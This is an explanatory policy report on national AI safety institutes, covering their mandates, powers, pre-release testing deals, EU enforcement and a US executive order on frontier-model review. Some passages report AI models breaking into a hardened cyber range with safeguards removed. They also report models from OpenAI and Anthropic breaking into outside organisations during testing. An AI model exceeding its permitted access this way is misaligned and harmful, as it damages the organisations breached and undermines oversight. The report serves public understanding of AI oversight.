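# National AI safety institutes: what they are charged with, how they test and advise, and how rules can keep up with the technology

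## What an AI safety institute is and why governments created them

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, studies the risks they pose and publishes advice on how to build and use them safely. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and others followed within a year. Most of these institutes cannot make rules or stop a company from releasing a model.

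On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network in every run they completed, even though the network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In response, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's public authority on computer security, urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

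### Basic concepts

The developer of a model is the company that trains it. A deployer uses the model in a product or an organisation. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model, for example, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. One company can be both.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the label shifts to newer models as the field advances. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, called the term contested. It also included in the institute's scope some narrow systems, built for a single task, that had a high potential for harm.

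An evaluation is a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that matter for safety. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when given suitable tools and enough computing budget. AISI's December test was a capability evaluation on a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers study attack or defence. The models started on a single machine that was connected to the network, but they had no login for the network. Their goal was to recover an administrator's password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password), and the testers gave them no guidance on how to do it.

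A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful action, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks its answers. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warned, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The results therefore show what the models can do, but give little indication of how easily a criminal could use that ability through the public product. The range also had no human defenders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

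Guidance, technical standards and binding rules differ in the consequences of ignoring them. Guidance is published advice that nobody is legally required to follow. A current example is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft that the US institute opened for public comment in November 2026. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", now the US executive branch's official term for AI.) The draft covers how to measure "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could manage alone.

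A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as one for a test method. Companies adopt it voluntarily unless a law or a contract refers to it. A supplier whose contract requires the standard can face a legal claim for not following it. A binding rule is a legal duty whose breach carries a penalty. The European Union's AI Act contains such duties. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the Act, can request information from developers and apply sanctions. Advice can also become part of the law if a standards body adopts it and a legislator later refers to the standard. An institute without legal power can therefore have some indirect influence over binding rules.

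### From taskforce to institutes, 2023–2024

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The Taskforce was set up to research and evaluate the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. Leading developers pledged to give it priority access to their models.

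The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced plans for an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to a letter to a House of Lords committee from the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). On 1 and 2 November, the UK hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, which the Taskforce opened with demonstrations of AI risks. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI "poses significant risks", according to the AI Safety Institute's third progress report.

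The institute opened on the summit's second day. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that it took over the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the two other jobs stayed in the science department as policy work. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money. By the third progress report, the institute had begun testing models before their public release.

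The White House announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same period, shortly after a presidential executive order on AI. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and standards, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutes for AI Safety* describes. Japan's institute had its first leaders by February 2024.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced an international network for AI safety. Several members had no institute yet. After Seoul, some of them set up a new body and some assigned the role to an existing one. The think tank CFG compared six of the bodies later that year, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*.

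| Body | Parent organisation | Funding on record in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Science department | £100 million at the start, yearly funding promised to 2030 |
| US AI Safety Institute | NIST | $10 million for 2024/25 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million for set-up |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unclear |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | Media and communications authority | About $37 million for set-up, in 2022 |
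| France AI Evaluation Center | Two national laboratories | Unclear |

Singapore gave the role of safety institute to a centre that dated from 2022. The EU gave it to the AI Office, whose original task was to apply the AI Act. CFG judged that the new institutions had moved faster. Within 74 days, the US institute had hired Paul Christiano to lead its safety work, whereas the AI Office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. CFG even concluded that the AI Office was not a safety institute. But early hiring is weak evidence of how good later testing will be, and CFG thought it was too soon to conclude firmly which model worked best.

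### Why governments chose bodies without regulatory power

Governments lacked people who understood the technology. The UK government admitted in the paper founding its AI safety institute that it could make effective policy on AI only if it understood AI better. Hiring was difficult because public bodies compete with very rich companies for engineers. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, the UK institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it wanted to hire. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. A private testing firm could not fully replace it because some evaluations, such as those on weapons, draw on secret knowledge that only governments hold.

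In 2023, the companies that built the leading AI models controlled access to them and did most of the evaluations themselves. There was no common standard of quality for this testing, and outsiders could not verify the results. Developers had pledged to give the UK government access to their models, but no law required them to. The government hoped the institute would become a trusted intermediary, partly because competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what rival developers can tell one another.

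It is debatable whether the lack of legal power helps in this role. CFG suggested that the AI Office might struggle to build trust with companies while also enforcing rules against them. However, *AI Safety Institutes* points out that the AI Office has legal guarantees of access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack. The disagreement is about whether developers reveal more to a body they trust or to one they must obey, and in 2024 neither approach had much of a track record.

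The science of testing was also young. The UK government conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that its safeguards work. It said that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. If a test cannot show that a system is safe, a law that permits release only after a pass would rely on a measurement that its own practitioners distrust. The government planned to gather evidence first and use it to inform regulation later. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* welcomed voluntary measures as an interim step while understanding of the technology developed.

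Waiting to regulate is risky, and the best argument for taking that risk seriously is in the founding paper, where the government wrote that the ability to build powerful systems was outpacing the ability to make them safe. CFG described the general trade-off. A government that gathers information before it acts may act too late, while one that commits to a course early may prepare for the wrong risks. CFG preferred to gather information first while building the capacity to act quickly once the risks were clearer. On that view, an institute helps a government prepare to regulate later, and its value depends partly on whether the government ever does.

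### An early description of what the institutes do

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gave an early account of the new bodies in 2024, in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. It grouped the UK, US and Japanese institutes together as a first wave. All three were technical government institutions, all had a mandate for the safety of advanced AI in particular, and none had regulatory powers. IAPS put safety evaluations at the centre of their work and described three functions around them:

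- Research meant mainly practical, experimental work on how to test models and make them safer.
- Standards meant guidelines and protocols intended to change what companies and governments do.
- Cooperation meant connecting government with industry and the wider society, and governments with one another.

The UK government's 2023 list was slightly different, naming evaluations, foundational research and the exchange of information. IAPS's separate heading for standards matters because standards are the most prescriptive part of an institute's work. A protocol sets out how to do something, whereas a research finding leaves that decision to its readers.

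IAPS also collected criticisms of the institutes. Some analysts thought they focused too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias, or national competitiveness. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. The criticism most relevant to the institutes' findings was that their closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. An institute that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason to avoid offending that developer.

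### Changes of name

The British body began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main government contact for testing (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's documents, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order, whose text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, covers only non-statutory documents and leaves the wording of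 US statutes unchanged.

### Two open problems

It is uncertain whether testing and advice make deployment safer when nobody has to act on them. A developer must first agree to hand over the model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that both companies would keep new models from AISI, although AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra in December. Other people must then act on the findings. Haigh's advice after that test included taking unneeded systems off the internet and fixing vulnerabilities within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he said none of this advice was new, and organisations that had ignored it before the test could continue to do so.

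Legal power would not be enough, because rules also have to keep up with the models. AISI spent five months building its December range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC then advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Legislators drafting rules to last for years are likely to misjudge progress even more badly than these specialists, who had direct access to the models. A law that names a particular test or capability may be obsolete before it takes effect, while one that avoids such detail leaves developers and courts to work out what it requires.

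## Mandates and legal powers, country by country

Of the bodies that do the work of an AI safety institute, only the EU AI Office can order a developer to hand over information or take a model off the market. The table compares the bodies' legal footing, tasks, resources and powers.

| Body and parent | Legal basis | Main tasks | Money and staff on record | Can it demand information? | Can it restrict a model? |
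|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute, science department | No statute | Testing for security risks, research on safeguards | £100 million at the start, £120 million more pledged in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | No | No |
| US: CAISSI, within NIST | Decision of the Commerce Secretary | Voluntary testing, guidelines, assessment of foreign systems | $10 million for 2024/25 | No | No |
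| EU: AI Office, European Commission | AI Act | Supervision of general-purpose models | €46.5 million for set-up; over 140 staff, then 38 more from July 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute, Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Test methods and guidance | Unclear | No | No |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute, state electronics research institute | AI Basic Act | Testing and research | Unclear | No, but the science ministry can | No |
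| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre, media and communications authority | Government designation | Research on testing | About $37 million for set-up, in 2022 | No | No |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute, industry department | Government decision | Research and testing | C$50 million over five years | No | No |
| France: INESIA, defence secretariat and economy ministry | Government decision | Coordination of existing laboratories and agencies | Unclear | No | No |
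| India: AI Safety Institute, electronics and IT ministry | Government programme | Research through partner institutions | Unclear | No | No |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute, industry department | Ministerial announcement | Monitoring, testing, sharing information | A$29.9 million | No | No |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Network of institutions | Research and dialogue abroad | Unclear | No, but the internet regulator can | No, but the internet regulator can |

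### United Kingdom

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No Act of Parliament created it or sets out its duties, so ministers can change its remit by announcement. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff monitor progress in the field, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and work on safeguards.

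It is unclear which department now oversees AISI. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, an article on UK cyber law, reports that the science department no longer exists and that the culture department has taken over its cyber security bill. AISI's website still named the science department in October 2026. A founding statute would preserve an institute's duties through such a reorganisation, but AISI has none, so its duties depend on the minister who inherits it. In October 2026 the government pledged another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

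Ministers used their freedom to change the remit in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, called this "the logical next step" at the Munich Security Conference. According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the new remit concentrated on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and left out bias and freedom of speech. The paper also notes that the institute changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" in its public material and removed references to AI creating "unequal outcomes".

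This remit covers a model that helps a criminal plan a fraud, but not a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on technology and society, warned that a whole range of harms could go unaddressed. Kore and Dhawan also claim that the new remit excludes the long-term impact of AI, but that is an overstatement. AISI still lists alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend) and control (limiting the damage if they do not) among its research topics, and both concern the danger that future systems will escape human direction. It has also run large experiments on how AI models persuade people.

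The government has no bill that would give AISI a statutory basis. In July 2024 the Labour government promised to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) criticised the lack of a bill some 20 months later, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham.

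Lord Tarassenko has proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on statutory powers for AISI, and these are the nearest thing to a legal basis for it. The bill is about protecting essential services, and Mondaq reports that some in government do not want to widen it much. A separate bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would prohibit superintelligent AI. It defines this as a system able to damage UK security because it can displace or get round the human authorities in charge, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government backing.

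The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that UK regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release (ITPro, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

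### United States

The US institute began with a coordinating role. *AI Safety Institutes* described its task in 2024 as bringing together organisations at home and abroad to develop robust standards for AI safety and testing. By the end of that year, the institute had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and a consortium of more than 290 members, according to the technology blog hey.paris.

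The renaming of June 2025 came with a list of six tasks. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. The list appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The mandate that NIST now publishes for CAISSI is almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a vaguer description of the NIST staff who are to help. The renaming in autumn 2026 therefore left the centre's work alone. Its present tasks are to:

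- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in), and for malign foreign influence through them;
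- coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of international standards.

The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code, but it would be much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model will escape human control. The list does not name that risk, although the words "such as" allow it to be included.

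In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that it said also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators from across government may take part. The mandate's restriction to unclassified tests therefore appears to limit which tests the centre leads, while allowing it to contribute to classified ones.

The centre can assess some foreign systems without the developer's consent. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

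The US centre's task of opposing foreign regulation fits poorly with its testing. EU law requires American developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models. The centre measures some of the same risks, and finding serious danger would strengthen the case for the kind of rule it has been told to resist. Foreign governments therefore have some reason to ask which findings the centre has chosen to publish.

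Observers disagree about how much changed in 2025. hey.paris argues that the centre now mainly helps AI products reach the market faster, while FedScoop judged at the time that its primary role seemed more or less the same. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that amount of testing supports FedScoop's view. But the centre's purpose did change to include competition with foreign systems and resistance to foreign rules, neither of which was part of the role that *AI Safety Institutes* described in 2024.

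hey.paris attributes the change to the institute's lack of a statute: it existed at the discretion of the executive, so a new president could give it a new mission. Leadership has been unstable as well. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned in July, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, to oversee the centre, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported.

### European Union

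The AI Office is a regulator with a safety unit. Before its enforcement powers began, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission then announced that another 38 people would monitor AI companies, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The Office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

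All developers of general-purpose models must keep certain documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", a category that includes chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the steps:

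1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office requests documents and other information from the developer. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. It can then require the developer to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.
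4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaches its duties, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. Exclusion from the EU market could cost it far more.

The Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for most other systems, and many were slow to prepare. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

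The Office sent its first formal requests that same August, most likely on the 24th. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq dates the requests to the 29th, but that must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th.

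Some requests were about safety, covering the security of developers' models, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not name the developers that received them. The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office.

It is not entirely clear whether these requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as distinct from models, the Act allows a "simple" request that a company may decline to answer, and the Office can fine the company only for a wrong or misleading reply. But requests about general-purpose models fall under Article 91, and Mondaq treats those as legally binding, with fines for ignoring them. The August requests were more likely binding, since they all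 concerned models.

The Office has since turned to two incidents from the summer, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during testing. It asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it contains exemptions for research and the models were still being tested. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the case who said the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

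### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for an AI safety institute, under the Minister of Science and ICT. The institute had already opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The Act empowers the minister to investigate companies and order corrections, so the institute does the research while the ministry enforces the law.

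Japan's institute is part of a public agency for computer security and skills. It publishes methods and guidance for safety evaluations but cannot compel companies to take part.

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is based at Nanyang Technological University and receives some of its funding from the national media and communications authority. The centre conducts research on testing and has no authority over developers.

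Canada launched its institute in November 2024 under the federal industry department, with C$50 million over five years. Part of the research runs through the National Research Council and part through CIFAR, which funds academic scientists.

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. INESIA links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national measurement laboratory. The Prime Minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it together with the economy ministry.

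India announced its institute in the same month, as part of an electronics and IT ministry programme. A central hub works with universities and other research institutions, and the government wants the research to reflect India's languages and social conditions.

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. Its job advertisements covered weapons misuse, cyber capabilities and loss of control. The blog hey.paris described this as a broad remit for the money, and pointed out that Australia builds no frontier models, so the institute might often get access to foreign ones only after their release.

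China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presented itself to foreign audiences in February 2025. It is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, with no single government testing body at its centre, and it represents Chinese AI safety research in international dialogue. Legal power over developers lies elsewhere, chiefly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It requires many public chatbot services to register and undergo a security assessment, which covers political content, before launch. The regulator can therefore keep a model from the public, on grounds that differ considerably from those of the western institutes.

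### Should the tester also be the regulator?

One argument for keeping institutes separate from regulators is that developers will be more candid with them. This concern underlies CFG's doubts about the AI Office. A developer that lends AISI an unreleased model risks an embarrassing result. If it lends the model to the AI Office, it also risks a fine, so its lawyers will want to limit what the testers see.

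Events in spring 2026 seemed to confirm this. AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off a debate about AI and hacking. The European Commission still had no access to the model after four or five meetings with Anthropic, The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The AI Office could not yet compel access, so Anthropic's reluctance shows little about how companies treat a regulator with working powers. Fear of the regulator also cannot explain everything the companies did. OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted in the same period. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández.

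The other argument for separating testing from regulation is speed. Testers without legal duties can rewrite a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete, while a regulator that bases a fine on a test has to apply it consistently and defend it in court. Kore and Dhawan see a conflict between the institutes' fast, iterative methods and the stability that legal enforcement requires. The UK institute was testing unreleased models within months of its launch, whereas the AI Office waited until August 2026 to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

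Critics reply that an institute without powers has no leverage. After the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models, AISI had regained access to major US models by October, according to ITPro. But AISI had no power to force either company to resume access and could only ask. The AI Office, by contrast, could follow up with requests backed by fines when it found the same two companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate that autumn.

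Because the institutes have little leverage, developers are also left to judge the safety of their own systems. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Some critics suspect that governments may use the institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation.

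The argument from candour justifies a separate testing body, but not going without a regulator. The Commons committee accepted both points and wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits.

This arrangement would still need a rule on what AISI passes to the regulator. If AISI had to report everything, developers would treat a voluntary test as an inspection and be as guarded as they would be with a single body. If it could keep its findings private, the regulator might allow the release of a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. One compromise would be to require AISI by law to report only findings above an agreed level of severity, so developers would know before a test which results could be used against them.

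## How an institute gets to test a model before release

The UK and US institutes rely on standing, voluntary agreements with the largest developers to test models before release, because they lack the EU AI Office's legal powers.

### What the developer and the institute agree

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first US agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The centre has since renegotiated both to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

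CAISI said when it announced the new agreements that developers frequently give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. With full safeguards, a model's refusals would hide what it can do.

The announcement gave no testing period. The centre said only that the agreements were flexible enough for it to respond rapidly to advances in AI. Without an agreed minimum, the testers probably have only until the developer's launch date, and a company trying to release before its competitors has a reason to keep testing short.

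The developer can use the findings to improve its product, though it does not have to. Experts from several government agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow classified tests, and the public is unlikely to learn their results.

The public learns little about the other tests either. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The centre says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it published no list with that figure that would let outsiders judge how thorough the tests were. The total also appears to include tests of models already on the market.

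By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others hoped that reporting to the White House would bring the centre more influence and money, since its budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

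Neither country's law requires developers to take part. If one declines, the institute can test its model only after release and, unless the model is open-weight, must use the public product with the safeguards on.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 a US executive order created another route for testing before release, in which the institute has only a minor role. The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that April. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May President Trump abandoned a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model.

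On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

The text of the order is in the Federal Register, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave 60 days to three bodies to design the process: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult NIST, among others. The process has three steps:

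1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

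Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as the period before public release.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although the US centre could still test it under its own agreements.

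The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed this voluntary approach. She said it would prioritise strengthening critical infrastructure and fixing vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

Events later that month made some observers doubt that the review was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

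The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI confirmed that the government had made a request but did not say it feared punishment. The agencies were also still writing the framework at the time, so the episode is better evidence of how the administration treats developers than of how the finished process works. Even so, a company that had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market would find such a request hard to refuse.

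### The secret framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials told a handful of technology companies that the framework would not be published, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported.

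Accounts differ on how much the companies knew before the meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Those three may have known the outline but not the final text.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it remained unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

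The White House has said little to defend the secrecy. Its officials plan to give the criteria and test methods only to developers and researchers who need them. One official said the government would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of the Axios report.

Security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. Hostile governments could learn from a published benchmark which attacks worry American officials most, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold.

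De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments have good reason to review models before release and that some technical details should stay secret. But she argues that the government can publish its rules without revealing its assessment methods, as US export controls have done for decades. These controls state the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures at which they apply, so a company can work out its obligations.

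De Mooy wants the government to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, so that developers can predict before training ends whether their models will be covered. She also wants a maximum length for reviews and a fixed list of possible outcomes. The order says "up to 30 days", but the GPT-5.6 case showed that nobody had defined when that period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. Under her proposal, the developer could release the model when the time ran out unless the government cited a legal power to restrict it. Developers would also get written reasons and a right of appeal.

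She proposes publishing yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their results. The security argument against publication is weak here, because an attacker could learn almost nothing from such figures about a model's abilities or how the NSA measures them. Congress could use them to see whether reviews were taking days or months, and how often they ended in a restriction.

The order also concentrates power in one official, the NSA's director, who both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this prevents outside experts from catching errors. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on money from developers. This would take extra time and resources, but many of these centres already have secure facilities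 and work with the agencies involved.

The choice of trusted partners is just as opaque. De Mooy reported in August that about 100 organisations had access, although the government had published no criteria for selecting them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, as it was suing to overturn a Defense Department decision that labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its technology.

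Secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the August briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers were left out of the briefing. Testing before release is especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies if a serious danger emerges later.

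### The UK and Claude Mythos 5.1

In June, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that the order also gave the US government an exclusive preview of covered models before any other partner. Three months later, the UK institute did not get pre-release access to an important model, for this or a similar reason.

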